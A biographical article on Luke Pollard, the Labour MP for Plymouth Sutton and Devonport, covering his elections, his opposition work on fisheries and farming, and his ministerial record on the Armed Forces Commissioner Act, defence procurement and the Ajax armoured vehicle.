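# Luke Pollard: from Plymouth MP to UK defence minister

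## From Plymouth to the opposition front bench, 1980 to 2024

Luke Pollard (born 10 April 1980) is a British politician who has represented Plymouth Sutton and Devonport, in south-west England, since 2017. He sits for Labour and the Co-operative Party, a smaller party that runs joint candidates with Labour. He has been a minister at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) since July 2024, first as Minister for the Armed Forces and, since September 2025, as Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry. His current job includes buying equipment, working with the defence industry and overseeing military AI. Before joining the government, he spent seven years in opposition, more than four of them working on fishing, farming and floods.

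Almost all British ministers are sitting members of Parliament. The leader of the party that commands a majority in the House of Commons becomes prime minister and chooses the government. The largest opposing party forms the Official Opposition, and its leader chooses a matching team of MPs as shadow ministers, the most senior of whom form the shadow cabinet. Each shadow minister scrutinises one part of the government and speaks for the party on it. Shadow ministers question ministers, propose changes to bills and work on policies for the next election, but they control no budget or civil servants. If the party wins, its leader often gives them the corresponding government posts but is not obliged to. Ministers hold one of three ranks. A Secretary of State heads a department and sits in the cabinet. A Minister of State ranks second and a Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State third, and each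 is in charge of part of the department's work. Pollard entered government as a Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State and became a Minister of State in September 2025.

### A naval seat

Pollard's constituency includes Plymouth's city centre, its waterfront and HMNB Devonport, the largest naval base in Western Europe. Much of its housing is terraces built for civilian dockyard workers, and defence is still one of the main local employers. For years it was one of the most closely contested seats in the country. Oliver Colvile won it for the Conservatives by 1,149 votes at its first election in 2010, and held it by 523 in 2015.

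Pollard has a family reason to talk about the Navy as well as a constituency one, since his father served on submarines based at Devonport. In his maiden speech in June 2017, he said he "grew up knowing how important strong defence is" to the city and the country, and immediately asked for more warships (Parallel Parliament, *Brexit and Foreign Affairs Debate*, 2017). He spoke as "a son of a submariner" in an April 2019 debate on the nuclear-armed submarines that Britain keeps permanently on patrol (Parallel Parliament, *Continuous At-Sea Deterrent Debate*, 2019). In January 2025, as a minister, he called himself a "Navy brat" (Beyond the Vote, *Speeches by Pollard*).

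Pollard has also used the family story politically. Labour fought the 2019 election under Jeremy Corbyn, a lifelong opponent of nuclear weapons, and Pollard complained that local Conservatives were portraying him as weak on defence. He replied with a long campaign page, *Luke's record on defence* (2019), which opens with his father and the city, then lists two years of naval campaigns. He wrote that Labour's long-standing position was to renew Trident, the submarine-launched missile system, and cited the page of the manifesto.

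### Work before Parliament, and four elections

Pollard read politics at the University of Exeter, graduated with a first in 2001 and became president of the students' union. He then advised the Labour politicians David Jamieson, who had been a Plymouth MP, and George Foulkes. After that he moved into public relations and lobbying, first as an account director at Edelman, a large PR firm. From 2009 he was head of public affairs at ABTA, the trade association for British travel agents, where his work included lobbying on the European Union's consumer rights rules. He ran ABTA's European development until 2014. From 2015 until his election he was a director of Field Consulting, where he advised rail, transport and construction firms, according to his official biography, *Luke Pollard MP*. The biography also lists spells at ITV, South West Water and Sainsbury's.

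So he came to the Commons knowing how outsiders try to change legislation. The Politics.co.uk profile *Luke Pollard* quotes him in a debate on the rules that protect holidaymakers when a travel company fails. He said he was now "on the other side of the fence", examining regulations he had once argued for on the industry's behalf.

Pollard won a seat in Parliament on his third attempt. He lost in South West Devon in 2010 and narrowly lost to Colvile in Plymouth in 2015, then beat him in 2017. The city council first announced his 2017 majority as 6,002 instead of 6,807 because a spreadsheet error had left out the votes from two wards.

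| Election | Pollard's votes | Share | Nearest rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 17,597 | 36.7% | Conservative, 18,120 | Lost by 523 |
| 2017 | 27,283 | 53.3% | Conservative, 20,476 | Won by 6,807 |
| 2019 | 25,461 | 47.9% | Conservative, 20,704 | Won by 4,757 |
| 2024 | 20,795 | 49.4% | Reform UK, 7,467 | Won by 13,328 |

His majority grew much more in 2024 than his own support did. He won about 4,700 fewer votes than in 2019, in a slightly smaller constituency with much lower turnout, and his share rose only a little. Most of the change came from the Conservatives, who fell to third place with 6,873 votes, just behind Reform UK, a party to their right. This split in the opposing vote made the seat look safe, although it had once been decided by a few hundred votes.

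### Ships, submarines and the Sound

Pollard first campaigned on the size of the fleet. In his maiden speech, he told the Commons that the 1997 defence review had called for 32 frigates and destroyers, and that the Navy had 19. The government had also cut its order for the Type 26, a frigate that specialises in hunting submarines, from 13 ships to eight. Pollard wanted more frigates and patrol craft, and he wanted the Type 26s to have their home port at Devonport. Parallel Parliament's *Shipbuilding Strategy* (2018) covers the debate he opened in January 2018 on the government's plan for naval shipbuilding. He got the home port, but the order stayed at eight. He also failed to have one of the ships named HMS Plymouth, a campaign that Colvile had started and the two men had worked on together in 2014.

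HMS Albion and HMS Bulwark, the Navy's two amphibious assault ships, were built to put Royal Marines ashore and were based at Devonport. When ministers considered scrapping them early, Pollard campaigned to keep them, and in 2019 he listed them as saved. An earlier fight over the helicopter carrier HMS Ocean had ended with her sale to Brazil. Pollard claimed most of the credit for saving Albion and Bulwark, though many others had also pressed the government to keep them. But in November 2024 the Labour government, in which he was by then a defence minister, announced that it would retire both ships.

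The retired nuclear submarines, thirteen of which lay at Devonport, were a harder problem because nobody wanted to pay to deal with them, though everyone agreed the problem existed. Within weeks of his election, Pollard was asking ministers to speed up their dismantling (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2017). He then introduced the Nuclear Submarine Recycling (Reporting) Bill in the 2017–19 session. It was a private member's bill, which is introduced by an individual MP and seldom becomes law without the government's help. It passed its first reading, which is a formality, and went no further before lapsing when the session closed in the ordinary way. Pollard blamed Boris Johnson's unlawful suspension of Parliament, but that is not quite right, because the Supreme Court had annulled the suspension two weeks earlier, in September 2019, which kept unfinished bills alive.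 He had more lasting success within his own party, which put submarine recycling in its 2019 manifesto.

He also used his maiden speech to call for Plymouth Sound, the bay on which the city stands, to become the country's first national marine park. The proposal came from Martin Attrill, an academic at Plymouth University. Pollard persuaded Labour to adopt marine parks as national policy, and in 2019 the city council and its partners declared the Sound a national marine park. The declaration was local and gave the park no legal powers of its own.

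### The environment brief and the Fisheries Bill

In July 2017 Sue Hayman, the shadow environment secretary, gave Pollard his first post, citing his work for the marine park and for Plymouth's fishing industry. He became her parliamentary private secretary, an unpaid aide who carries messages between a senior politician and other MPs. On 30 July 2018 he became shadow minister for flooding and coastal communities in her team. Hayman lost her seat at the December 2019 election, and in January 2020 Pollard replaced her as shadow environment secretary, joining the shadow cabinet. He backed Keir Starmer for the Labour leadership that winter, and Starmer kept him on.

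Brexit dominated Pollard's brief because Britain was leaving the EU's common farming and fishing policies and needed laws to replace them. On the Agriculture Bill, he demanded a legal guarantee that trade deals would not let in food produced to lower standards than British farmers had to meet. He also wanted the Trade and Agriculture Commission, a temporary advisory body, made permanent so that it could report to MPs on every deal. He argued in October 2020 that labels would not be enough, because about half of farm output goes to caterers and food processors, where the diner never sees a packet. Parallel Parliament's *135 Luke Pollard debates involving the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* includes the speech. Ministers made the commission permanent in law soon afterwards but refused the guarantee.

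The Fisheries Bill shows how Pollard worked and how much an opposition spokesman can get. It gave ministers the power to license boats and share out quota, the amount of each kind of fish a fleet may catch. Labour and its allies in the House of Lords had amended the bill before it reached the Commons. Clause 18, which Labour called its "jobs in coastal communities" amendment, provided for a national landing requirement, under which boats fishing under a UK quota would have to bring two-thirds of that catch ashore in UK ports. Pollard defended it on 1 September 2020 at second reading, the debate on a bill's principles. In Parallel Parliament's *Fisheries Bill [Lords]* (2020) he argued that each job at sea supports ten on land, in markets, processing and repairs, so landing more fish at home would create jobs without anyone catching more. He also wanted quota moved to small boats, which by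 his figures had 6% of the quota and two-thirds of the jobs. He said that shifting 1% or 2% of the total catch to them could raise what they could land by a quarter.

The existing rule was weak, and the dispute was about why. Since the 1990s larger UK-registered boats had needed to show an "economic link" to Britain, mainly to stop foreign owners from registering a boat in Britain, using British quota and taking the fish elsewhere. Owners could satisfy the rule by landing half the catch in the UK, hiring half the crew from British coastal areas, spending half the running costs there, or giving up some quota to the under-10-metre fleet. In committee, where MPs go through a bill line by line, Pollard said companies were using the other options to avoid landing half their catch in the UK, and cited a Welsh trawler that landed 84% of its catch abroad.

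TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 18* (2020) also records the case against him, and parts of it were good. Robert Goodwill, a former fisheries minister, pointed out that boats land in France or Spain because the buyers are there. If the fish has to be landed in Britain first, someone must pay to truck it back across the Channel, and the fisherman gets less for it. Victoria Prentis, the fisheries minister, said the bill already let the government set landing conditions through licences. Owners who chose to donate quota instead were passing about £3 million of it a year to small English boats, the fleet Labour wanted to help, and she said a blunt landing rule might end that. Pollard conceded that the clause did not respect the powers of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments, and Labour had proposed a rewrite to confine it to England. His answer on price was weaker. He said, in effect, that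 the jobs ashore were worth having and that Conservatives who worried about fishermen's income should also worry about new border checks. The committee removed the clause by ten votes to seven.

Labour tried again on 13 October 2020, when the whole House considered the bill. Streetguide's *Fisheries Bill [Lords]* (2020), a copy of the official record, sets out three amendments in the names of Pollard and his deputy, Stephanie Peacock, who presented them:

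- Amendment 1 would have added to the bill's objectives a target that at least 65% of seafood caught in English waters should come ashore in English ports. It lost by 335 votes to 196.
- Amendment 2 would have made environmental sustainability the law's overriding aim, ahead of its other objectives. It did not go to a vote.
- Amendment 3 would have banned boats over 100 metres long, the so-called supertrawlers, from protected areas in English waters. It lost by 331 to 197.

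(TheyWorkForYou's *Fisheries Bill [Lords]* (2020) gives 329 to 194 for the last of these. On either count no Conservative voted for it.)

The supertrawler ban was popular, and Greenpeace had reported that such ships fished for nearly 3,000 hours in protected British waters in 2019. But the ban was also the amendment with the clearest technical weakness. Prentis said that ships of that size mostly fish in open water, while most protected areas exist to conserve reefs and sediment on the seabed, which smaller boats damage by dragging nets along the bottom. A ban based on length would not have stopped those boats. Peacock replied that the areas were also meant to shelter animals such as dolphins, which a seabed test ignores. She accepted a Conservative MP's correction that there were eight jobs on land for each one at sea, not ten.

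On the day of those votes the government opened a consultation on raising the landing share to 70%. "A Labour party policy," Pollard called across the chamber. Prentis answered that the government had promised in 2018 to reform the link. Both had a point, but the final rules supported neither side's boast. Defra, the environment department, had proposed abolishing the crewing alternative, the loophole Pollard had complained about, but the rules kept it. Read reported in the trade paper *Fishing News* (*Economic links strengthened after consultation*) that from April 2022 an English-registered boat could comply by landing 70% of its quota species in the UK, drawing 70% of its crew from UK residents, or handing over 20% of its quota. Pollard welcomed what he called the government's acceptance of Labour's policy and said "the proof will be in the enforcement". Boats could still comply without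 landing their fish in the UK, which clause 18 had set out to change.

### Keyham, and a demotion

On 12 August 2021 a man with a licensed shotgun killed five people in Keyham, a district of Pollard's constituency, and then himself. At the end of the month Starmer temporarily gave the environment brief to Daniel Zeichner so that Pollard could be with his community. Pollard returned to the role on 5 October but lost it in a reshuffle on 29 November.

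The Politics.co.uk profile quotes Pollard's letter to Starmer, in which he wrote that the leader had asked him to "stand back" because he wanted to take the shadow cabinet in a different direction. Pollard said he would press for faster action on climate and nature, for proportional representation, and for "bolder changes on gun laws after the shooting in Keyham". The same profile cites a *PoliticsHome* report that party insiders were surprised, since they saw him as a moderate and a loyalist. According to that report, Starmer offered Pollard his pick of the junior briefs, but he reportedly chose the back benches. The account of the offer and his response rests on unnamed sources, but Pollard did announce in the letter that he was returning to the back benches and to Plymouth issues.

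### Shadow armed forces minister

Pollard returned to the front bench on 3 February 2022, after nine weeks away, as shadow armed forces minister. This was a junior post outside the shadow cabinet, under the shadow defence secretary, John Healey, and an obvious fit for an MP from Devonport. When Labour won the general election in July 2024, Pollard became armed forces minister.

He already had public positions on much of the brief, mostly from the 2019 campaign page, and a few are specific enough to compare with what he later did in office. For example, the Conservatives said they were spending 2% of national income on defence, but Pollard wrote that they reached that figure only by counting war pensions, that the true figure was 1.9%, and that Labour would spend "a genuine 2%". NATO's rules allow pensions in the total, so he was objecting to a change in what Britain chose to count. He can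 expect to face the same argument when he quotes spending percentages as a minister.

Pollard also wanted new supply ships for the Royal Fleet Auxiliary, the civilian-crewed service that carries fuel, food and ammunition to the fleet, to be built in British yards by British workers, and he said this had become Labour policy. He had made the same argument about Appledore, a north Devon shipyard that closed for lack of orders. He argued that building at home keeps yards open and preserves skills, and so protects the country's ability to arm itself. It can also cost more or take longer, which his campaign page did not mention but a minister in charge of buying equipment has to weigh.

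He had also started a campaign for better pay and recognition for the auxiliary's crews, who he believed did the Navy's work without fair reward. Of the three, this was the most direct promise to a particular group of people, many of whom had links to Plymouth. In July 2024 he joined the department that employed them.

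## Minister for the Armed Forces, July 2024 to September 2025

Pollard became armed forces minister on 9 July 2024, five days after the election. The government's page *Minister of State (Minister for Armed Forces)* lists the duties of the post under his Conservative predecessors: military operations, NATO planning, the three services, the permanent overseas bases, national resilience, and defence policy towards Ukraine, Russia, the United States and much of the rest of the world. James Heappey held the post from 2022 to 2024 and Leo Docherty for the last few months of the Conservative government, both as Ministers of State, one rank above Pollard.

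While Pollard was armed forces minister, Maria Eagle was responsible for procurement, shipbuilding and industry, according to *Minister of State (Minister for Defence Procurement and Industry)*. Al Carns, a former colonel, was responsible for personnel policy, forces families and veterans, according to *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for Veterans and People)*. Carns succeeded Pollard on 6 September 2025.

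Most legal powers over defence belong to "the Secretary of State", who throughout this period was John Healey. A junior minister can use them on his behalf, but the Secretary of State sets the department's policy, and every minister must defend the government's position in public or resign. Much of what Pollard said in office therefore announced or defended somebody else's decisions. In October 2024 Pollard (2024), in *Army Structural Change*, told MPs that the Army would merge its three healthcare corps into a Royal Army Medical Service, and described the merger as "the Government's decision". The day before, he had answered a question on AUKUS, the defence partnership with Australia and the United States, by reporting the direction Healey had given at a meeting of the three countries' defence ministers (Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence*). It is hard to tell from outside how far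 he shaped either matter. He had more discretion over legislation, because the minister in charge of a bill has to argue for each clause and negotiate changes.

### The Armed Forces Commissioner Bill

Labour had promised in its manifesto to create an independent commissioner to look into the welfare of service personnel. Britain already had a Service Complaints Ombudsman, but Healey told MPs the role was too narrow. The ombudsman could take up a grievance only after the forces' own complaints system had dealt with it, and could judge only whether the process had been reasonable. Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces Commissioner Bill* (2024) records his speech, in which he said the German parliamentary commissioner, which dates from 1959, had inspired the new post.

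Welfare was in Carns's brief, but Pollard took the Armed Forces Commissioner Bill through the Commons. Pollard (2024), in *Luke leads Armed Forces Commissioner Bill through committee stage in Parliament*, called himself "the Minister responsible for this Bill".

| Date | Stage | Government lead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2024 | Commons second reading | Healey opened, Pollard closed | Bill went to committee |
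| December 2024 | Commons committee | Pollard | Evidence and line-by-line scrutiny |
| 21 January 2025 | Commons report and third reading | Pollard | Bill went to the Lords |
| Spring 2025 | Lords stages | Lord Coaker | Peers added whistleblowing amendments |
| 3 June 2025 | Lords amendments in the Commons | Pollard | MPs accepted five, rejected two |
| 11 June 2025 | Return to the Lords | Coaker | Peers proposed a new version |
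| 2 July 2025 | Return to the Commons | Pollard | MPs rejected the new version |
| 23 July 2025 | Return to the Lords | Coaker | Peers gave way |

The Act lets serving personnel and their families go to the commissioner, outside the chain of command, about anything in service life, including kit, food, housing and bullying. The commissioner decides what to investigate, can demand information from the MOD, can visit military sites in the UK without notice and reports to Parliament. The office also took over the ombudsman's work. But the commissioner can only recommend changes. The defence secretary chooses the commissioner, funds the office, approves its staffing and can refuse access to a site for reasons of national security or safety.

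Opposition MPs tried to loosen some of those controls in January 2025. Pollard's replies appear in *Luke Pollard*, Parallel Parliament's collection of his speeches. He said that a legal right to act without any interference would stop ministers from keeping the commissioner out of secret sites, which the Conservatives themselves had wanted to protect. He put the commissioner's funding at about £5 million a year and said a commissioner who ran short could complain in the annual report. He refused to add recruits to the commissioner's remit because that would bring in 150,000 applicants a year. He also refused to require formal engagement with the veterans' commissioners. To reassure MPs about gaps between commissioners, he said the defence secretary could appoint an interim one.

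### The argument over whistleblowers

Resistance lasted longer in the Lords, where Baroness Goldie, a former Conservative defence minister, persuaded peers to give the commissioner an explicit function of investigating whistleblowers' concerns. Under the wording in UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Commissioner Bill*, a whistleblower would be someone in the forces, or a relevant family member, who raised a welfare concern about another person in the forces.

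Pollard told MPs on 3 June that the commissioner could already investigate all of this and that anyone could already raise it, so the change would have no practical effect. He offered instead an amendment to stop the commissioner's reports from identifying people who had complained. The Liberal Democrat Helen Maguire replied that a complaint usually seeks to put something right for the person who makes it, whereas a whistleblower reports serious wrongdoing in the public interest, often at great personal risk (Westminster Brief's copy of the official record, *Armed Forces Commissioner Bill*, 2025). Hiding names in a published report would not protect a whistleblower from retaliation. MPs still rejected the main Lords amendment by 319 votes to 180, according to the Labour MP Valerie Vaz (2025).

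Goldie came back on 11 June with a version that combined the whistleblowing function with the government's wording on anonymity. Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces Commissioner Bill Debate* (2025) includes part of the text. This time Pollard had a stronger case. He said the new clause created a separate kind of investigation without the powers of an ordinary one. The commissioner would have no right to enter sites or obtain documents for it, and the defence secretary would have no duty to co-operate. A whistleblower could therefore get a weaker investigation than someone making a routine complaint about housing repairs.

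Mark Francois, who now held Pollard's old job as shadow armed forces minister, did not really dispute this. He asked why, if the clause was too weak, the government had not written a stronger one. He also noted an apparent mistake by Pollard, who had told another MP that the amendment did not include family members. Francois read out its definition of a whistleblower, which did include them. Westminster Brief's *Armed Forces Commissioner Bill* (2025) covers this second debate, in which Pollard also argued that the word "whistleblower" might put people off. Francois called that "plainly daft" and said the Armed Forces Act, which the bill was amending, already used the term.

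The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which protects workers who report wrongdoing, does not explicitly cover members of the armed forces, and neither side's wording addressed that gap. Pollard said the MOD gave them the same protections through its own policy, which he promised to update. But a department can change a policy without asking Parliament, and a soldier may find a policy harder to enforce than a legal right. Goldie's amendments would have given the commissioner another function without giving soldiers a new right against retaliation.

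Goldie agreed in July to let the bill pass after Pollard and Coaker wrote to her offering a review of whistleblowing across defence, under Carns. The review would cover whether existing policies worked and whether the law needed to change, according to UK Defence Journal's *Whistleblowing in defence to face full ministerial review*. According to Westminster Brief's *Armed Forces Commissioner Bill*, Goldie thanked both ministers for listening, and the Liberal Democrat Baroness Kramer said the outcome was better than anything she had hoped for. Lord Beamish, a former Labour defence minister, warned that governments use reviews to bury awkward subjects and said the MOD tended to protect itself. Coaker promised that this review was real and that the government would publish its findings.

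Pollard kept the Lords' wording out of the bill, but he had to concede more than he first offered. He had been on the other side of this argument in 2020, when a Conservative minister told him that existing powers already covered much of what he wanted from the Fisheries Bill.

### The first commissioner

The bill became law on 3 September 2025, three days before Pollard changed jobs, according to the MOD's press release *First ever armed forces commissioner selected to champion service personnel and families* (2026). He had said the commissioner would be in place in 2026. Ministers had planned to fill the post through open recruitment, but this failed to produce an appointment, according to *Defence Committee endorses interim appointment of Polly Miller-Perkins as Armed Forces Commissioner* by the British Armed Forces Federation, which represents service personnel. Healey then chose Miller-Perkins,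 a retired RAF air commodore, without a competition. She started a one-year term on 30 March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces Commissioner* (2026).

MPs immediately asked about the independence that Pollard had said was secure. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Pre-appointment hearing for the Armed Forces Commissioner* (2026), the chair, Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi, noted that Miller-Perkins might apply for the permanent post, and that Healey would then decide whether to keep her. Emma Lewell, a Labour MP, contrasted her position with the German commissioner's, because in Britain the defence secretary controls the funding and staffing. Miller-Perkins replied that she had a record of "speaking truth to power" and would work transparently. The committee backed her, but a good first commissioner does not remove its worry about how the office works. Pollard had left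 the post by then and the choice was Healey's, but Pollard had resisted amendments on appointment, funding and independence, and had presented the interim power as a safeguard.

The Conservative Lincoln Jopp objected instead that the whole office undermined the chain of command. He would rather have made commanders do better. Pollard had argued during the bill's passage that people needed somewhere to go when they could not trust their commanders. He called the death of Jaysley Beck, a young soldier who took her own life after a sexual assault, a "wake-up call" for the forces.

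### The Strategic Defence Review

Keir Starmer commissioned the Strategic Defence Review (SDR) within two weeks of taking office. Three outsiders wrote it: Lord Robertson, a former Labour defence secretary and head of NATO; General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired Army officer; and Fiona Hill, a Russia specialist who had worked in the White House. The government published it on 2 June 2025 and accepted all 62 recommendations.

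The review said the forces should prepare for a major war in Europe alongside NATO allies, after decades of smaller campaigns further away. Its proposals on size were fairly modest. It recommended an Army of at least 100,000, including 73,000 regulars, with a small increase in regulars and 20% more active reserves when funding allowed. To improve readiness, it called for bigger stocks of weapons, factories that could raise production quickly, and better protection of the UK itself. The largest changes were to the make-up of the forces. Crewed ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles would work with large numbers of uncrewed and autonomous systems, and a shared digital network would pass information about targets between the services.

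Healey presented the review to the Commons, and Pollard's documented part in it was smaller. In October 2024 MPs asked him about the Global Combat Air Programme, under which Britain, Japan and Italy are developing a fighter aircraft. He called it important and said work was continuing alongside the review, according to Beyond the Vote's *The Westminster lens*. The day after the review was published, he used the whistleblowing debate to set out what it meant for personnel, including £1.5 billion for military housing. He argued that better treatment would help keep people in the forces and that troops who could rely on each other would fight better.

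The main criticism of the review was about money. In December 2025, after Pollard had moved to his next post, Francois told him that the reviewers had been adamant that it needed defence spending of 3% of GDP, and that the government could not name the year it would reach that level. Pollard replied that spending would reach 2.5% by April 2027 and 3% in the next Parliament. Parallel Parliament prints the exchange alongside Pollard (2025), *Ajax Armoured Vehicle Investigation*. Francois's point stood, because the next Parliament could last several years and Pollard did not name a year within it. The government left decisions about which of the review's recommended purchases it could afford, and when, to a later Defence Investment Plan.

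### Answering for the government

In October 2024, Pollard reported to the Commons on the "Triples", Afghan special units that Britain had trained and funded. Many former members applied to move to Britain after the Taliban took power, and the MOD refused some who should have qualified. The previous government had ordered a review of about 2,000 decisions, and Pollard said officials had so far overturned about a quarter of those they had re-examined. Critics suspected that British special forces had blocked men who might give evidence to an inquiry into alleged unlawful killings by the SAS. Pollard said the review had found no malicious intent and blamed failures to find and share records. Those failures could explain the mistakes, but not whether special forces should have had a say in the decisions. Pollard kept responsibility for Afghan resettlement in his next job (see *Minister of State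 (Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry)*). However, Healey made the statement in July 2025 when the government disclosed that an official had leaked the details of thousands of Afghan applicants.

Pollard also had to answer for the government's policy on prosecutions over the Troubles in Northern Ireland, although the Northern Ireland Office was in charge of it. A 2023 Act had offered conditional immunity from prosecution for offences committed during the Troubles, and Labour was replacing it. Francois attacked the change during the whistleblowing debate on 3 June, citing a petition to protect veterans that had more than 131,000 signatures. Pollard said the courts had repeatedly found the Act unlawful, so any new government would have had to replace it. Sir Julian Lewis, a former chair of the Defence Committee, objected that the courts had rejected it "at least in part", which was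 a fairer description, and asked for a time limit on prosecutions. Pollard said he would make sure that Northern Ireland Office ministers had heard him.

On 23 June 2025, after American aircraft had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Pollard refused in an interview to say whether the UK supported the strikes. The interview was awkward, but a junior defence minister could not reasonably have announced a position that the prime minister had not taken.

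Pollard had been freer to criticise defence cuts in opposition. On becoming a shadow defence minister, he attacked "Tory defence cuts" and called for "proper investment in our armed forces" (Luke Pollard MP, 2022). As a minister he had to accept Healey's cuts, including the retirement of HMS Albion and HMS Bulwark. Healey argued that neither ship was due to return to sea before its planned retirement in the 2030s, and that keeping them cost £9 million a year. If so, Pollard's earlier campaign to save them did little more than keep them formally in service. But his government retired them before it had replacements ready.

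## Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry, from September 2025

On 6 September 2025 Keir Starmer promoted Pollard to Minister of State and gave him Maria Eagle's work on procurement and industry, with "readiness" added to the title. His duties, listed in *Minister of State (Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry)*, include reforming how the MOD buys equipment and getting it to the troops on time. He also oversees arms exports, military aid to Ukraine, private investment in defence, the department's land and buildings, military AI, and British work on AUKUS and the Global Combat Air Programme.

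Pollard explained the new title that week at DSEI, a large arms fair in London. In *Minister Pollard speech at DSEI* he said Starmer had not wanted a "like for like replacement" for Eagle. He argued that the forces had to be able to use equipment as well as buy it, and that they were "only as strong as the industry that stands behind them". He gave Ukraine as an example. An army in a long war uses up its shells, missiles and drones, so how long it can fight depends on how fast factories replace them. He added that Britain would be less likely to have to fight a war if its forces and industry were visibly ready for one.

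This is a good argument for factories that can raise production quickly. It gives less support to his other claim, that defence should be "an engine for growth". Spare production lines and full warehouses cost money in peacetime and may add little to the economy, and a contract can create many jobs without making the forces readier. Pollard presented readiness and growth as a single aim. He joked that the MOD press office had given him a cake each time he said "engine for growth".

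### The Defence Industrial Strategy

Pollard presented the Defence Industrial Strategy to the Commons on 8 September, two days after taking the job. Eagle had led the work on it. The strategy came with £773 million of funding. He announced £250 million for "defence growth deals", which pay for skills and infrastructure in areas with defence firms, and £182 million for training, including five technical colleges. The first growth deals would go to South Yorkshire and to his own city, Plymouth.

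Pollard promised to use "every lever available" to favour firms based in Britain. A new office would help small companies get MOD contracts, and the department would publish a list of its planned purchases five years ahead so that firms could invest with more confidence. He also announced Britain's first offset policy, which would require foreign companies that win contracts to put work or investment into the British economy. Dhesi, the Defence Committee's chair, warned that earlier attempts at this had raised costs and made contracts more complicated, and asked how Pollard would stop suppliers from adding the cost to their prices. Pollard replied that Australia and South Korea did it and that the model worked, but he did not say who would pay.

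James Cartlidge, the shadow defence secretary, had been procurement minister until the 2024 election. He welcomed the help for exports and skills but said that the strategy was months late and that buying had largely stopped since Labour took office. He also said that ministers had reached their headline figure for defence spending, 2.6% of GDP by 2027, by counting the intelligence budget, and that the MOD's own budget would be only 2.2%. Pollard had made the same kind of complaint about war pensions in 2019. In his reply to Cartlidge, he did not address the calculation. He said that the MOD had signed 900 contracts since the election, and that it was "a bit cheeky" of Cartlidge to complain about a mess he had once been in charge of.

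At DSEI he was blunter about his own department, saying "The Ministry of Defence is too slow." He wanted to cut five-year procurements to two years, two-year ones to one year, and six-month ones to two or three months. He asked companies to send him the "stupid rules" that held them up. In his previous job, he said, the MOD had dropped 100 outdated medical rules for recruits, including one that turned people away because they had owned an inhaler at the age of three. He also described a defence site in his constituency that had spent £1.5 million on diesel for generators over two years because nobody could get approval to spend £70,000 on repairing the cables to the grid. He proposed accepting more risk and trusting "the people that know what they're doing".

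The New Medium Helicopter competition, on which Leonardo's Yeovil factory depended, soon became a large test of the promise to buy from firms based in Britain. Cartlidge had pressed Pollard about it, and Pollard had told him to wait for the Defence Investment Plan (DIP). On 3 March 2026, while the plan was still unpublished, the government chose Leonardo's AW149. The announcement in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026) linked the choice to spending more of the defence budget with "British-based firms". Leonardo is an Italian company, so "British-based" here refers to where the work and jobs are, not who owns the firm.

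### Ajax: the decision to declare it ready

Ajax is a family of tracked armoured vehicles that the Army wants mainly for reconnaissance. The MOD chose the American company General Dynamics to supply it in 2010, with a fixed budget of £5.5 billion, and expected the vehicles by 2017. It has ordered 589, which General Dynamics assembles in Merthyr Tydfil, south Wales. By about 2019, noise and vibration were making soldiers ill, and the MOD stopped trials and payments in 2020. In 2023 the barrister Clive Sheldon reported that people working on the programme had struggled to report bad news to their superiors. Forces News' *Minister puts blame on MOD officials over assurances he gave* sets out this history.

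By autumn 2025 the Army wanted to declare initial operating capability for Ajax, meaning that a first batch of vehicles was ready for service and it could send a squadron on operations. Pollard knew the programme's past and asked for written confirmation that the vehicle was safe. He got it from General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, and Andy Start, then the acting National Armaments Director, who was in charge of buying equipment. Forces News' *Head of the Army told me Ajax was safe to operate* reports that Pollard later quoted their note to MPs: "the objectively gathered evidence shows Ajax is demonstrably safe to operate". He announced the milestone in early November and told reporters that engineers had fixed the noise and vibration.

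About two weeks later, Forces News reported that three soldiers of the Household Cavalry faced medical discharge with vibration injuries. On 22 November, soldiers fell ill during Exercise Titan Storm on Salisbury Plain, some after 10 to 15 hours in the vehicles. Four days later, Pollard (2025) told Parliament that around 30 people had reported symptoms, none of them life-threatening, and that he had paused all training on Ajax. The MOD later raised the number to 35.

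At the Defence Committee on 2 December, Dhesi asked Pollard whether officials had misled him. Pollard declined to say, but told MPs that ministers would commission a review of the advice. Six days later, Cartlidge told the Commons that he had received the same assurances when he was the minister, and that officials had misled them both (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Pollard has been accused of reassuring the public too readily. He answers that he relied on written advice from the most senior people available, and he had gone further than usual to get it. A minister cannot test an armoured vehicle himself, and Cartlidge did not blame him, though as an opponent he had reason to. But Pollard had grounds for more doubt, because reports of vibration had resurfaced that summer and Sheldon had already described how warnings got lost before reaching senior staff. A letter from the top of the same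 organisation was only as reliable as the information that had reached its signatories. Cartlidge said his own reforms in 2024 had called for a second opinion on projects, and he now wanted one from outside the MOD. Pollard did bring in outside specialists on noise and vibration, but only after the soldiers had fallen ill. He had also told reporters that the problem was fixed, when he knew only that the Army had told him so.

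### Ajax: five inquiries and a bigger bill

Cartlidge told Pollard to "fix it, or fail it". Fred Thomas, the Labour MP for the neighbouring Plymouth seat, asked whether the government had the confidence to scrap a programme that was still making soldiers ill. Gerald Jones, whose constituency includes the Merthyr factory, reminded him that more than 700 people worked there. Pollard promised to end "the saga one way or another" but would not decide how until he knew what had gone wrong. Markson (2026) reported in *MoD planning 'phased approach' to Ajax restart* that a soldier suffered vibration injuries in a separate reliability trial later in December, and that the MOD then stopped the trials too.

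| Inquiry | What it examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Accident Investigation Branch | The incident on Salisbury Plain | Did the first work at the scene, then passed the case to the Army's team |
| Ministerial review | Advice to ministers and senior staff | January 2026: briefings had understated the safety risks |
| Army Safety Investigation Team | Causes of the symptoms | April 2026: several causes, no single one |
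| Independent expert panel | Human, medical and technical factors | July 2026: 41 recommendations |
| Simcock review | Events before the November 2025 declaration | November 2026: the vehicle had not been fit for operations |

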